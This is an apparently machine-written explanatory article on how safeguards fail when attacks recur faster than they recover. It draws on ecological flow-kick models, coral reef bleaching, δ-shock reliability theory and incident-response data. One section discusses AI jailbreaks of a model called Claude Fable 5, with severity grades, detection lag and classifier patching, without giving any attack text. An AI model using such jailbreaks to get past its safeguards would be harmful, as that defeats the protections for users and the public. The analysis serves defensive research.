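# Attack frequency versus recovery time in the failure of safety mechanisms

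## What does it mean for attacks to arrive faster than a safeguard recovers?

A safety mechanism, or safeguard, is anything that keeps a system within safe limits, such as a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, a team that watches for incidents, or a rule that stops people from cutting corners. Attacks and accidents weaken safeguards, and repair restores them. A safeguard that can withstand any one attack can still fail if the next comes before it has fully recovered from the last. Ecologists study the same problem in lakes, and reliability engineers study it in machines under repeated strain.

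If a filter needs 5 days of repair after each new attack and attacks come 30 days apart, it works below full strength for a sixth of the time. If attacks come 10 days apart, that share rises to half. At 4 days apart, the filter never returns to full strength, because each attack arrives a day before the previous repair is complete. A test of the filter against any one attack would give the same result in all three cases, because only the spacing between attacks differs.

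A *shock* is an attack, an incident or an open violation that lowers a safeguard's working strength. The *return interval* is the time between one shock and the next, and its inverse is the attack frequency. *Recovery time* is the time from a shock until the safeguard is back to the strength it needs. When shocks come at regular intervals, the share of time the safeguard spends below that strength is the recovery time divided by the return interval, up to a maximum of one. Real attacks are seldom regular, so some intervals can be very short even when the average is well above the recovery time.

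Once repair falls behind, the outcome depends on *shock size*, the share of full strength that one shock removes. Suppose each attack removes 20% of the filter's full strength and repair restores 4 percentage points a day, so recovery takes 5 days, as before. If attacks come every 4 days, repair restores only 16 points before the next attack removes another 20. The low points fall from 80% to 76%, then 72%, and so on. The ninth attack, 32 days after the first, leaves the filter at 48%. If the filter needs at least half its strength to work, it survives the first eight attacks and fails on the ninth.

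*Resistance* is how little strength a safeguard loses in a given shock, and it is separate from speed of repair. *Resistance, recovery, and resilience*, a paper on ecosystems, defines resilience as the two together, since a system can keep its state by withstanding a disturbance or by recovering from it quickly. A filter that lost 10 points per attack, with the same repair crew, would recover fully in two and a half days, and its losses would never start to accumulate.

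The example also assumes that repair continues at the same pace however weak the filter gets. This is often too optimistic, because tired reviewers make mistakes that create more work. A *tipping point* is a level of strength below which a system keeps declining even if the attacks pause. Ecologists have worked out how repeated shocks push a system past such a point.

### Jailbreaks and patches

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help breaking into computer networks. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to provide the forbidden help anyway. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one only lets through requests that the classifier was blocking out of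 caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

A *patch* is a change that closes a known flaw. In ordinary software it is corrected code, which every organisation running the software has to install. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the job as identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches. For an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, the patch may be a retrained classifier, which the developer installs once for everybody. This is quicker to deploy, but it makes a jailbreak fail only most of the time, whereas a code fix can remove a flaw outright.

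Anthropic made such a repair to Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards, and the controls ended on 30 June. Users regained access the next day, 22 days after the model's release.

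People still disagree about how large this shock was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the suspension, describes a potential narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls the severity contested and gives an account less flattering to Anthropic, in which the government acted after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

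A common scale for jailbreak severity might have helped, and Anthropic has since drafted one with partner companies. It runs from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last, and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. It is the closest thing in current practice to a measure of shock size, but it measures danger to the world, not how much the filter has weakened, so a jailbreak's rating drops to 0 once common tools can do what it unlocks. Assessors may also raise the rating when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, so the scale partly reflects recovery time as well as size.

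### What counts as recovered

A filter has recovered when it again stops the new attack at the required rate without turning away too many ordinary requests. The new Fable 5 classifier does well at stopping the attack but, as a result, flags harmless coding and debugging work more often than its predecessor did, as Anthropic concedes. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) takes from ecology a distinction that applies here, between recovery as a return to the earlier stable state and recovery as arrival at a different one.

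Recovery time depends heavily on the required rate. In the simplest models, the gap left by a shock closes at a speed proportional to its size, so it shrinks quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and never closes completely. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) therefore follows the ecologist Pimm in measuring recovery by the time the gap takes to shrink to 1/*e*, about 37%, of its original size. Suppose that time is 2 days and a shock removes 20 percentage points of a filter's strength. After *t* days the gap is 20·*e*^(−*t*/2) points, so the filter returns to 95% after 2·ln 4, or 2.8 days, but takes 2·ln 20, or 6 days, to reach 99%. If attacks come every 4 days, the filter recovers between them when the required rate is 95% but not when it is 99%.

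An oversight team consists of the people who notice incidents and act on them, and its strength is the attention they can give. Anthropic is creating such a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A burst of reports is a shock to the team, which has recovered when it has cleared the extra cases and can examine the next one properly. Whether a team appears to recover depends on the period considered. *Modeling social resilience* points out that a system may return to near normal from day to day and still lose that ability over decades. A team that clears its queue every evening but gradually loses its experienced members would be in the same position, probably over a much shorter period.

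It is harder to tell when a norm has recovered. A norm is a rule that holds because people expect one another to keep it, for instance that nobody at a company releases a product before the safety tests are complete. If a manager openly releases one early and faces no consequences, everyone else learns that the rule can be broken. A patch can't restore the norm. It has recovered when people keep the rule again and expect their colleagues to do the same. It may instead settle into a weaker version, in which people finish the tests first unless the launch is important. That version can be stable, and from outside it may look like recovery.

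### The clock starts at the attack

To repair a safeguard, someone has to notice the attack, diagnose it, build a fix, test it, deploy it and confirm that it holds. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, describe much the same stages for organisations under cyberattack. They call working out how far an incident reaches one of the hardest parts of diagnosis, and warn that doing it superficially can leave the attacker active on other machines. For recovery, they recommend that staff check restored systems before putting them back online, monitor them afterwards, and declare recovery over only when set criteria are met. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, similarly distinguish between two tasks for AI developers: spotting a new jailbreak in time, and developing, testing and deploying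 a response.

A safeguard can regain strength before the last stage of recovery, because defenders can contain an attack with a workaround that lasts hours or weeks while they build the permanent fix. The suspension of Fable 5, for example, prevented misuse through jailbreaks by blocking all use of the model.

The stage of recovery that defenders most easily leave out is the first, *detection lag*, which is the time that passes before anyone notices the shock. An attacker can use a hole as soon as they find it, so a defender who starts counting at detection misses part of the exposure. In break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). For espionage cases, and for cases of North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired,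 Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the median at 122 days.

These figures come from company networks, and the lag for filters may be shorter or longer. If the filter that takes 5 days to repair also has a 14-day lag before discovery, its recovery time is 19 days. With attacks 30 days apart, it is below full strength 63% of the time instead of 17%. With attacks 10 days apart, it is never at full strength, but a team that measures recovery time from discovery would report that it is at full strength half the time.

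A long delay before detection also makes the next stage harder. Mandiant found that intruders using the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the attacker got in is often gone by the time anyone looks.

Defenders often can't start responding until someone else tells them about an attack. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the organisation first learned of the attack from an outside source, and in 14% it learned from the attackers themselves. Outsiders have few ways to report jailbreaks. Most AI labs exclude them from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, though Anthropic has opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model, at some commercial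 cost, so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks. It thinks perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer at present, so much depends on how fast it can detect and respond to jailbreaks.

Incidents seem to have become both more frequent and slower to recover from. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare when NIST issued the previous edition of its incident guide in 2012, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. They say incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. This is a general observation, and they give no measurements over time. But if it is even roughly right, many organisations that once had long periods at full strength would now have very few.

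### Three ways to fail

A safeguard can also fail for reasons that have little to do with timing, such as a single shock that is too large. Reliability engineers call this the extreme shock model. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) describes a system that fails as soon as one shock exceeds a critical size, as a house does in a strong enough earthquake. Fast repair does not prevent this kind of failure. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own proposal, writing that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where one harmful answer from an AI model can directly cause substantial damage.

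Attacks also outpace recovery when the damage is never repaired. *Catastrophic failure and cumulative damage models* (2021) describes a house that collapses after a series of smaller earthquakes, once their total damage passes a fixed limit. Longer gaps between the earthquakes delay the collapse but do not change how many the house can withstand. Attackers can deliberately prevent recovery. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups, which lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, now also destroy backups and login systems, so that the victim must pay or rebuild.

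The remaining possibility is that the system could survive and recover from each shock alone, but the shocks come too close together. Arunachalam (2016), in *Generalized Shock Model Based On The Frequency of Shocks*, starts from a model in which a system fails whenever two successive shocks fall less than a time δ apart, where δ is the recovery time. By that rule, the filter with attacks every 4 days fails at the second attack. Arunachalam generalises the model so that the system fails only on the *k*-th shock that follows too soon after the one before. The filter that lost 20 points at a time and failed on the ninth attack behaved like a system with *k* = 8.

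Spreading the same shocks further apart distinguishes this failure from the others. If the safeguard then survives indefinitely, the shocks were coming too close together, and the relevant comparison is between attack frequency and recovery time. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) makes a related distinction in ecology, between resilience to large isolated disturbances and resilience to repeated ones. Actual cases can be mixed, since a large shock that doesn't destroy the safeguard may leave damage that allows a smaller shock to destroy it later.

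Some gaps are already too short for people to repair anything. Often one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Eight hours was long enough for an alert team to clean the infected machine before the second group got access.

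## What happens to ecosystems that are hit again before they recover?

Fires, storms and heatwaves repeatedly hit the same forests and reefs, so ecologists have long asked how much time an ecosystem needs between shocks. That depends on how the ecosystem recovers as well as how fast. Under frequent shocks, some ecosystems decline to a lower level and stay there, while others withstand the shocks for a while and then collapse.

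### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists use the word resilience in conflicting senses. *Return times and resilience* quotes Pimm, who in 1991 defined it as how fast a variable returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. In Pimm's model, the variable's distance from equilibrium takes the same time to shrink by a given proportion, such as 90%, whether it starts small or large. In most other models, this is true only of very small distances. *Return times and resilience* warns against assuming that a system that recovers well from small disturbances will also recover from large ones, because if that were true, nobody would ever need to take precautions.

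Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defines *stability* as how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and *resilience* as how much disturbance it can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. The fir and spruce forests of eastern Canada are very resilient but not very stable. The spruce budworm, an insect that is usually very rare there, has broken out six times since the early 1700s, and each outbreak destroyed much of the mature balsam fir. Spruce and birch suffer less, so they become more common during an outbreak. Young fir then grows back and crowds them until the next outbreak. The mix of trees keeps changing, but the same species have lasted for centuries, partly because the outbreaks stop fir from driving out the others.

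Other systems in Holling's review withstood a lot of disturbance and then changed abruptly. A small crater lake in Italy stayed poor in nutrients from the last ice age to Roman times, while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake soon became rich in nutrients and algae. In the Great Lakes, intensive fishing of sturgeon, herring and whitefish brought in large catches for a long time before the populations suddenly crashed. The populations showed no sign of recovering when the fishing eased.

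Holling explains such changes by a *domain of attraction*, the set of states from which a system can recover. The edge of this domain is a tipping point. For an animal population, it may be the density below which individuals have so much trouble finding mates that deaths exceed births and the population dies out even if the fishing stops. Some sudden changes stay within the domain. Lakes that had filled with algae after years of sewage improved once cities sent the sewage elsewhere, though slowly, because nutrients had built up in the mud.

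Resilience can mean the ability to absorb a shock or the ability to recover from one. When shocks repeat, the two are linked, because how much a system can absorb depends on how far it has recovered from the last shock.

### The flow-kick model

*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* models the size and spacing of shocks together. The system recovers under its own dynamics for a time τ (the flow), then loses an amount *k* all at once (the kick), and the cycle repeats. τ is the return interval from the previous section, and *k* is the shock size.

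Meyer, Fusco and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models*, apply this to the logistic equation, the simplest law of population growth in a limited space:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the population as a share of the most the habitat can hold. Growth depends on having survivors to reproduce (the *x*) and room to grow into (the 1 − *x*). It is fastest when the habitat is half full and very slow when it is nearly empty or nearly full. One unit of time is how long a tiny population takes to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

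To find out whether the population can last, call its level just after a shock *y*. Under the logistic equation the ratio *x*/(1 − *x*) grows by a factor of *e*^τ in time τ, so by the end of the recovery period the population has reached

*e*^τ·*y* / (1 + (*e*^τ − 1)·*y*).

The next shock removes *k*. The population holds its own if this brings it back exactly to *y*:

*e*^τ·*y* / (1 + (*e*^τ − 1)·*y*) − *k* = *y*.

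Multiplying out and dividing by *e*^τ − 1 gives a quadratic equation:

*y*² − (1 − *k*)·*y* + *k*/(*e*^τ − 1) = 0.

This has a real solution only if (1 − *k*)² is at least 4*k*/(*e*^τ − 1). Solving for *e*^τ turns the condition into *e*^τ ≥ ((1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*))², or

τ ≥ 2 ln((1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*)).

If the gap between shocks is longer than this minimum, the equation has two solutions. The population settles at the higher one, but if it falls below the lower one, each further cycle leaves it smaller. If the gap is shorter than the minimum, growth cannot make up for the loss at any population size, and the population dies out wherever it starts.

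Meyer and colleagues compare two patterns of harvesting. One removes 0.096 of the full population every 0.4 units of time, and the other removes 0.6 every 2.5 units. Both remove an average of 0.24 per unit of time. The formula gives a minimum gap of 0.385 for the small harvests, so 0.4 is just long enough, and the population settles into a cycle between 0.55 and 0.64. The minimum gap for the large harvests is 2.77, so 2.5 is too short.

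Starting from a full habitat, the population collapses after seven large harvests. The first six leave it at 0.40, 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.06. After the sixth it grows back only to 0.44, and the seventh removes everything. From the second harvest to the fourth, the low point drops by less each time, so an observer could easily conclude that the population was levelling off.

Large, rare shocks do more harm here because the population grows slowly both near its maximum, where it has little room to grow, and near zero, where few are left to reproduce. A harvest of 0.6 takes it from the first state to the second, while small, frequent harvests keep it near the middle, where it grows fastest. If the average loss stays at 0.24 per unit of time while the harvests get larger and rarer, the population starts to collapse when they reach about 0.34 every 1.4 units of time. The population can sustain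 an average loss of at most 0.25 per unit of time under continuous harvesting, about 0.22 with harvests of 0.6, and about 0.15 with harvests of 0.9.

A population can survive repeated shocks without recovering from them. Under the small harvests, the population never gets above 0.64. A safeguard that followed the same law and needed 80% of its strength to work would be useless the whole time, without ever collapsing. If shocks of 0.6 came every 3 units of time instead, the safeguard would drop to 0.29 after each one but climb to 0.89 before the next, so it would work for part of each cycle.

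Ecologists often measure a system's resilience by its distance to a threshold, which is the largest single shock it can take. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* finds that this measure overestimates resilience when shocks repeat. In a logistic model, a population at carrying capacity can lose 99% of its members in a single shock and still recover, given time. Repeated harvesting creates a threshold that, unlike a true tipping point, exists only because of the harvests. With small harvests, this threshold is 0.36. A population that fell to 0.3 would die out if the harvests continued but recover fully if they stopped.

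### How general is the result?

Meyer and colleagues find the same effect of timing in a model of predators and prey. When people harvest the predators at an average rate of 0.2, the predators survive if the harvests come 1 unit of time apart and die out if they come 4.5 apart. The timing of beneficial events such as rain matters too. In a simple model of dry-land vegetation, plants need more rain on average to survive if it comes in rarer, heavier bursts, so longer droughts can turn the land barren even when total rainfall stays the same. Meyer and colleagues caution against drawing biological predictions from such a simple model, but they note that a more realistic one with random storms gives a similar result.

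In *Not all disturbances are created equal* (2020), Commander and White compare the effects of shock size and frequency, again with predators and prey. For each combination of size and frequency, they ran 2,500 simulations of 500 years, with shocks in random years, and counted how often the prey fell below 5% of its starting level. A given percentage increase in shock size raised the risk of such a fall more than the same percentage increase in frequency. Commander and White also cite an earlier model of corals competing with seaweed, in which rare severe disturbances threatened the corals more than frequent small ones.

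Reef scientists nevertheless often treat size and duration as interchangeable. They measure heat stress in *degree heating weeks*, which count two weeks at 1°C above normal the same as one week at 2°C above. Commander and White grant that the measure predicts bleaching well, but argue that the same simplification could go wrong elsewhere.

A longer gap between shocks of the same size can only help a single population, but it does not always help a system with several interacting parts. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* describes cases in which a longer gap between shocks of constant size pushes the system into a different state. This could happen, for example, if the parts recover at different speeds, so that a later shock hits them when they are in a worse combination.

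Schreiber (2025), in *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, extends the theory to communities of species and tests it on a model whose numbers come from experiments with lakeshore plants in Ontario, some of which help others grow. In the model, disturbance can drive a species to extinction without harming it directly, by disrupting the help it gets from another. Protections that rely on each other might fail in the same way, for instance if an oversight team depends on a filter to keep its caseload manageable.

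### Recovery without collapse

The logistic equation makes recovery depend on what is left. Many things do not recover that way. If repair comes from outside, Pimm's model, in which the gap closes at a speed proportional to its size, is a more natural choice:

d*x*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *x*)

where *r* is the speed of repair. Recovery is now fastest when the system is weakest. If the shortfall just after a shock is *s*, repair shrinks it to *s*·*e*^(−*r*τ) by the next shock, which adds *k*. The shortfall stays the same from cycle to cycle when *s* = *s*·*e*^(−*r*τ) + *k*, and so it settles at

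*s* = *k* / (1 − *e*^(−*r*τ)).

The formula has a solution for any shock size and any gap between shocks. More frequent shocks push the system's low points down smoothly, with no sudden collapse. If the formula gives a shortfall above 1, each shock takes the system to zero, and repair starts from there.

| Shocks | Average loss per unit of time | Low point if recovery is logistic | Low point if recovery is proportional to the gap (*r* = 1) |
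|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 every 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 every 2.5 | 0.24 | collapse | 0.35 |
| 0.6 every 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

For the second kind of recovery, the average shortfall over a whole cycle is *k*/(*r*τ), which is 0.24 for both of the first two patterns. Rarer, larger shocks make the low points deeper but leave the average unchanged. A safeguard of this kind still fails if its low point is below the strength it needs, but it comes back as soon as the shocks become smaller or rarer.

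How worrying a run of attacks is therefore depends on which law fits the safeguard. A classifier that its developer can retrain from stored data is probably closer to the second law, because the developer can rebuild it however badly it is performing. A team whose experienced members train the new ones is closer to the logistic law, because the team regrows more slowly when fewer experienced members remain.

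### Shocks that strike in different places

The models so far represent an ecosystem as a single number, so they can't show a fire burning one hillside and sparing the next. Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2018), in *The Impact of Spatial and Temporal Dimensions of Disturbances on Ecosystem Stability*, simulated a strip of land on which living matter grows and spreads to its neighbours. Each shock removed the same total amount, but some wiped out everything in a small area while others thinned out a larger area or the whole strip.

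Zelnik and colleagues tried three laws of recovery. In the first, growth was logistic. In the second, a patch always recovered in the end, but very slowly if the damage was severe. In the third, a patch had a tipping point at 40% of its full level, below which it died off. A dead patch could recover only when life spread back into it from its surroundings, which they call *rescue*. They chose the settings so that no single shock could destroy the whole system.

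When shocks were rare, the response to one shock predicted the response to many, and fluctuations in the system's total grew in proportion to the frequency of shocks. Above a certain frequency, this prediction failed because new shocks landed near patches that had not yet recovered. The damaged patches merged into large clusters, and the total fell further than the response to single shocks would suggest. The whole system could then die out, but only under the one of the three laws that gave patches a tipping point.

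The threshold frequency depended on how widely each shock spread its damage. For patches with a tipping point, an intermediate spread did the most harm. A shock that pushes a medium-sized area just below the tipping point needs no extra force, because the area then dies off on its own. A concentrated shock uses more force than necessary to kill a small area, while a thinly spread one leaves every patch able to recover.

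These results are purely theoretical, as Zelnik and colleagues say, and they assume that shocks strike at random times and places. An adversary who aims beside the last damaged patch could presumably do the same harm with fewer shocks. (Random timing and deliberate timing get a section of their own, after this one.)

### Coral reefs

Coral reefs are the best-documented case of shocks becoming too frequent for an ecosystem to recover in between. When the water is too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white, which is called bleaching. If the heat lasts, many of them die. Reefs take far longer to grow back than the heatwave lasted.

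Hughes, McCulloch and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial and temporal patterns of mass bleaching of corals in the Anthropocene*, examined bleaching records from 100 reefs worldwide from 1980 to 2016. The median time between severe bleaching events at a reef fell steadily over that period, to 6 years. According to Mongabay's *Reef bleaching five times more frequent now than in the 1980s* (2018), severe bleaching used to be about a fifth as common, which would put the earlier interval at around 30 years. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the fastest-growing corals take 10 to 15 years to recover, and that a mature reef with its full mix of species takes much longer. The typical interval is now about half the recovery time of fast-growing corals, though it used to be longer than that recovery time.

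More recent figures come from the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN), whose latest assessment draws on 36,886 sites. GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026) estimates that global bleaching events destroyed about 6.5% of the world's hard coral cover in 1998–1999, 9.9% in 2010–2011, 6.6% in 2016–2017 and 8.9% in 2023–2024. Reefs had about eleven years between the first two events, and then only five or six. After the third event, cover grew by about 6% in relative terms between 2017 and 2019, which shows reefs can still recover quickly when the heat lets up.

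If nothing had grown back, four losses of that size would have added up to about 28%. Average hard coral cover actually fell from 30.2% of the reef surface between 1980 and 2009 to 27.3% between 2020 and 2024, a relative decline of only 9.5%. The comparison is rough, because the first event falls within the earlier period and the fourth came near the end of the later one. Still, regrowth has clearly made up for much, but not all, of the damage. In GCRMN's simulations, cover continues to decline if global bleaching keeps returning every five to six years. The report's lead author, Manuel González Rivero, expects many reefs that suffered in 2024 to get little more than a year before the El Niño of 2026 heats them again.

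The Great Barrier Reef has had even less time to recover. It bleached in consecutive years for the first time in 2016 and 2017. Xinhua's *Late monsoon gives Great Barrier Reef reprieve from coral bleaching* (2026) counts six mass bleachings between 2016 and 2025, or one every 1.8 years on average, although an individual reef may escape some. Littlely's *Data demonstrates a Great Barrier Reef crisis* reports that in the 2025 survey, two of the reef's three regions had their largest yearly loss of coral since monitoring began in 1986. The northern region lost about a quarter of its coral cover.

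The next yearly survey by the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2025/26* (2026), found that coral cover in the north had risen from 30.0% to 35.1%, regaining about half of what it had lost. Cover rose from 28.6% to 31.6% in the central region and barely changed in the south. If such frequent shocks were enough to make the reef collapse, the survey should have shown further decline. GCRMN's *AIMS Long Term Monitoring Program Annual Summary Report 2025-26 released* (2026) describes cover as close to its 40-year average.

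Luck is part of the explanation, because the shock that was due that year turned out small. The summer of 2026 was again hotter than average, but a late monsoon brought cloud and cooled the water. AIMS's *Relief for recovering Reef as monsoon cools waters* (2026) reports that this helped the reef's initial recovery. The measure also matters. Coral cover is how much of the seabed has living coral, whatever the species, so fast-growing corals can restore the total years before the slow-growing ones return. A reef may have recovered by that measure and still be far from the mature reef that Hughes and colleagues have in mind.

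So far, the reef evidence supports the view that damage accumulates when reefs don't fully recover between disturbances, but it is weaker evidence for a tipping point. Worldwide coral cover has fallen in steps, as it would with or without a tipping point, and the Great Barrier Reef has rebounded from losses that might have been the start of a collapse.

### Forests that burn too soon

In some forests and shrublands, the deadline for recovery is much sharper. Many trees and shrubs in fire-prone regions die in a fire but leave seeds behind, often in cones or woody fruits that open in the heat. The seedlings need years to mature and build a new store of seeds. Suppose a species needs 12 years. Fires 15 years apart do it no lasting harm, even over a century. But a single fire after 8 years kills all the young plants before they have seeds, and the species disappears from the site unless seeds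 arrive from elsewhere.

A population of such a plant can survive any number of well-spaced fires, even though each one kills every adult, but a single short gap between fires can wipe it out. The average interval therefore doesn't predict well whether the population will survive. The rescue that Zelnik and colleagues describe also matters here, because living neighbours can reseed a small burnt patch but not the middle of a very large one.

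Enright and colleagues (2015) argue in *Interval squeeze* that climate change threatens these plants in two ways. Hotter, drier weather brings fires closer together. It also lengthens the time the plants need between fires, because they grow more slowly, produce fewer seeds and lose more seedlings after a fire. A species that needed 12 years between fires and had 15 might soon need 16 and get 10. Nelson and colleagues describe the same two changes in cybersecurity.

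### Survivors that withstand more

The models above assume that every shock is the same size, but a system may get better at withstanding shocks as it goes through them. Hughes and another group of colleagues checked this on the Great Barrier Reef, which bleached in 2016 and again in 2017. In *Ecological memory modifies the cumulative impact of recurrent climate extremes* (2019), they found that northern reefs that had bleached severely in 2016 bleached less in 2017 than their exposure to heat would have predicted.

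There are two likely reasons. Individual corals may have adjusted to heat, which would be a real gain in resistance. Or the most sensitive corals may have already died, leaving tougher ones that the second heatwave was less likely to kill. In that case, the improvement in the second year partly reflects the loss of corals in the first.

A small gain in resistance can prevent extinction if it comes early enough. The logistic population that loses 0.6 every 2.5 units of time dies out at the seventh shock. At that spacing, the largest loss it could withstand indefinitely is about 0.55. If greater resistance cuts the loss to 0.55 from the fourth shock onwards, the population stops declining and settles at a low point of 0.26. If the same gain comes only after five full-size shocks, the population still dies out, because it is already too small to withstand repeated losses of 0.55.

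### Slower recovery as a warning

The speed of recovery may help ecologists predict a collapse before it starts. At a tipping point, growth and decline balance exactly, so the system doesn't change. Just above that point, the system recovers, but slowly at first. Each time the distance to the tipping point halves, recovery takes longer by the same amount. *Return times and resilience* derives long recovery times in this way, from shocks that push a system close to the tipping point.

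As conditions get worse, an ecosystem's healthy state and tipping point draw closer together, and the ecosystem takes longer to recover from even small disturbances. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. Repeated shocks can also cause it. Suppose that, in the logistic model with shocks of 0.6, a small extra disturbance leaves the population slightly below its usual low point. If the shocks come 5 units of time apart, 4% of that shortfall remains one cycle later. At 4 units apart, 13% remains, at 3 units 46%, and at the limit of 2.77 the shortfall doesn't shrink at all.

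The slowdown appears only when the population is tested at its low points during the series of shocks. A nearly full population recovers from small losses at the same speed however often it has been hit, so a test on a rested system would give no warning.

Slow recovery can also occur when an ecosystem is not near a tipping point. The repair process may simply be slow, as in Pimm's model, which has no tipping point, or the latest shock may have been larger than earlier ones. In the second of Zelnik and colleagues' models, badly damaged patches recovered very slowly and looked much like patches near a tipping point, but they always came back.

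Slowing recovery looks like a more reliable warning of collapse than it is, because researchers have often tested it on systems already known to have collapsed. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, while the underlying conditions stayed the same. Among the runs that ended in collapse, the usual indicators gave a higher rate of false alarms, because a chance decline that ends in collapse tends to look like a gradual loss of resilience. Measuring how often slowing is followed by collapse requires also counting the systems that slowed down and did not collapse.

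An ecosystem can also collapse without warning. In simulations by Zelnik and colleagues, a system with a tipping point could collapse because shocks became more frequent, even though each patch's ability to recover had not changed. They suggest testing for the tipping point itself by comparing recovery from shocks that do the same total damage over areas of different sizes. If recovery takes longest after shocks of medium extent, patches probably have a tipping point, because those shocks push the most ground just past it. Researchers can make this comparison before a collapse, but they need records of many shocks to similar places.

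## How long does a defence last when attacks come at random, or when the attacker picks the moment?

A safeguard that takes 3 days to recover will always be ready for the next attack if attacks come exactly 30 days apart, but if they come at random and only average 30 days apart, two will eventually fall so close together that the second hits before it has recovered. Reliability engineers can calculate how long such a safeguard lasts on average against random attacks. An attacker who chooses the timing can make it fail much sooner, and computer scientists have looked for defences that withstand this kind of attacker too.

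### Random attacks

Arunachalam starts from the *δ-shock model*, in which a system fails as soon as two shocks occur less than its recovery time δ apart. *On the Failure Rate Function of a System under the δ-Shock Model*, by Farhadian, Jafari and Lorvand, traces this model to a 1999 paper by Li, Chan and Yuan. It is simpler than the flow-kick model because failure depends only on the time between shocks, not on how much strength the system has left.

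Engineers usually assume that the shocks follow a *Poisson process*, which means that they arrive at a constant average rate λ and the chance of a shock in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. The chance that a gap between shocks is longer than *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*). Short gaps are fairly common. If shocks come every 30 days on average, 9.5% of gaps are shorter than 3 days.

To find the mean lifetime *L*, start the clock just after a shock. The next shock comes after 1/λ on average. With probability *e*^(−λδ) it comes late enough for the system to have recovered, and the system is then back where it started, with an average of *L* still to go. Otherwise it fails at that shock. So

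*L* = 1/λ + *e*^(−λδ)·*L*,

which gives

*L* = 1 / (λ(1 − *e*^(−λδ))).

When λδ is small, 1 − *e*^(−λδ) is close to λδ, so the mean lifetime is about 1/(λ²δ). The rate is squared because more frequent shocks produce more gaps in any given period and also make a larger share of those gaps too short.

| Average gap between shocks | Recovery time | Share of gaps that are too short | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
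| 30 days | 3 days | 9.5% | 315 days |
| 15 days | 3 days | 18% | 83 days |
| 30 days | 1.5 days | 4.9% | 615 days |
| 30 days | 17 days | 43% | 69 days |

Doubling the number of shocks cuts the mean lifetime to about a quarter, and halving the recovery time roughly doubles it. The last row adds Mandiant's median detection lag of 14 days to a 3-day repair. A defender who left out the lag would expect the safeguard to last more than four times as long as it does.

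These figures count the gap before the first shock, as if a shock had hit when the clock started. Finkelstein, Lorvand and Farhadian (2026), in *On a run-based δ-shock model with two critical levels*, explain how to adjust for a system that starts out fresh. The first shock can't destroy such a system, so it lasts one average gap longer, and the first three lifetimes in the table become 345, 98 and 645 days.

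Individual lifetimes vary widely around the mean. Arunachalam's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 343 days for the first row, which is more than the mean. About three in ten such safeguards would fail within 90 days and half within about 208 days, but almost a third would last a full year. A year without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard can cope with the attacks it faces.

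The safeguard's mean lifetime depends heavily on the Poisson assumption. Farhadian and colleagues note that for independent gaps of any distribution, the mean lifetime is the average gap divided by the share of gaps that are too short. If gaps are equally likely to be any length from 0 to 60 days, the average is still 30 days, but only 5% of gaps are shorter than 3 days, so the safeguard lasts 600 days on average instead of 315. If gaps range from 2 to 58 days, it lasts 1,680 days. A defender who knows only the number of attacks per year can't tell which of these cases applies.

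### Near misses, ageing and unequal attack rates

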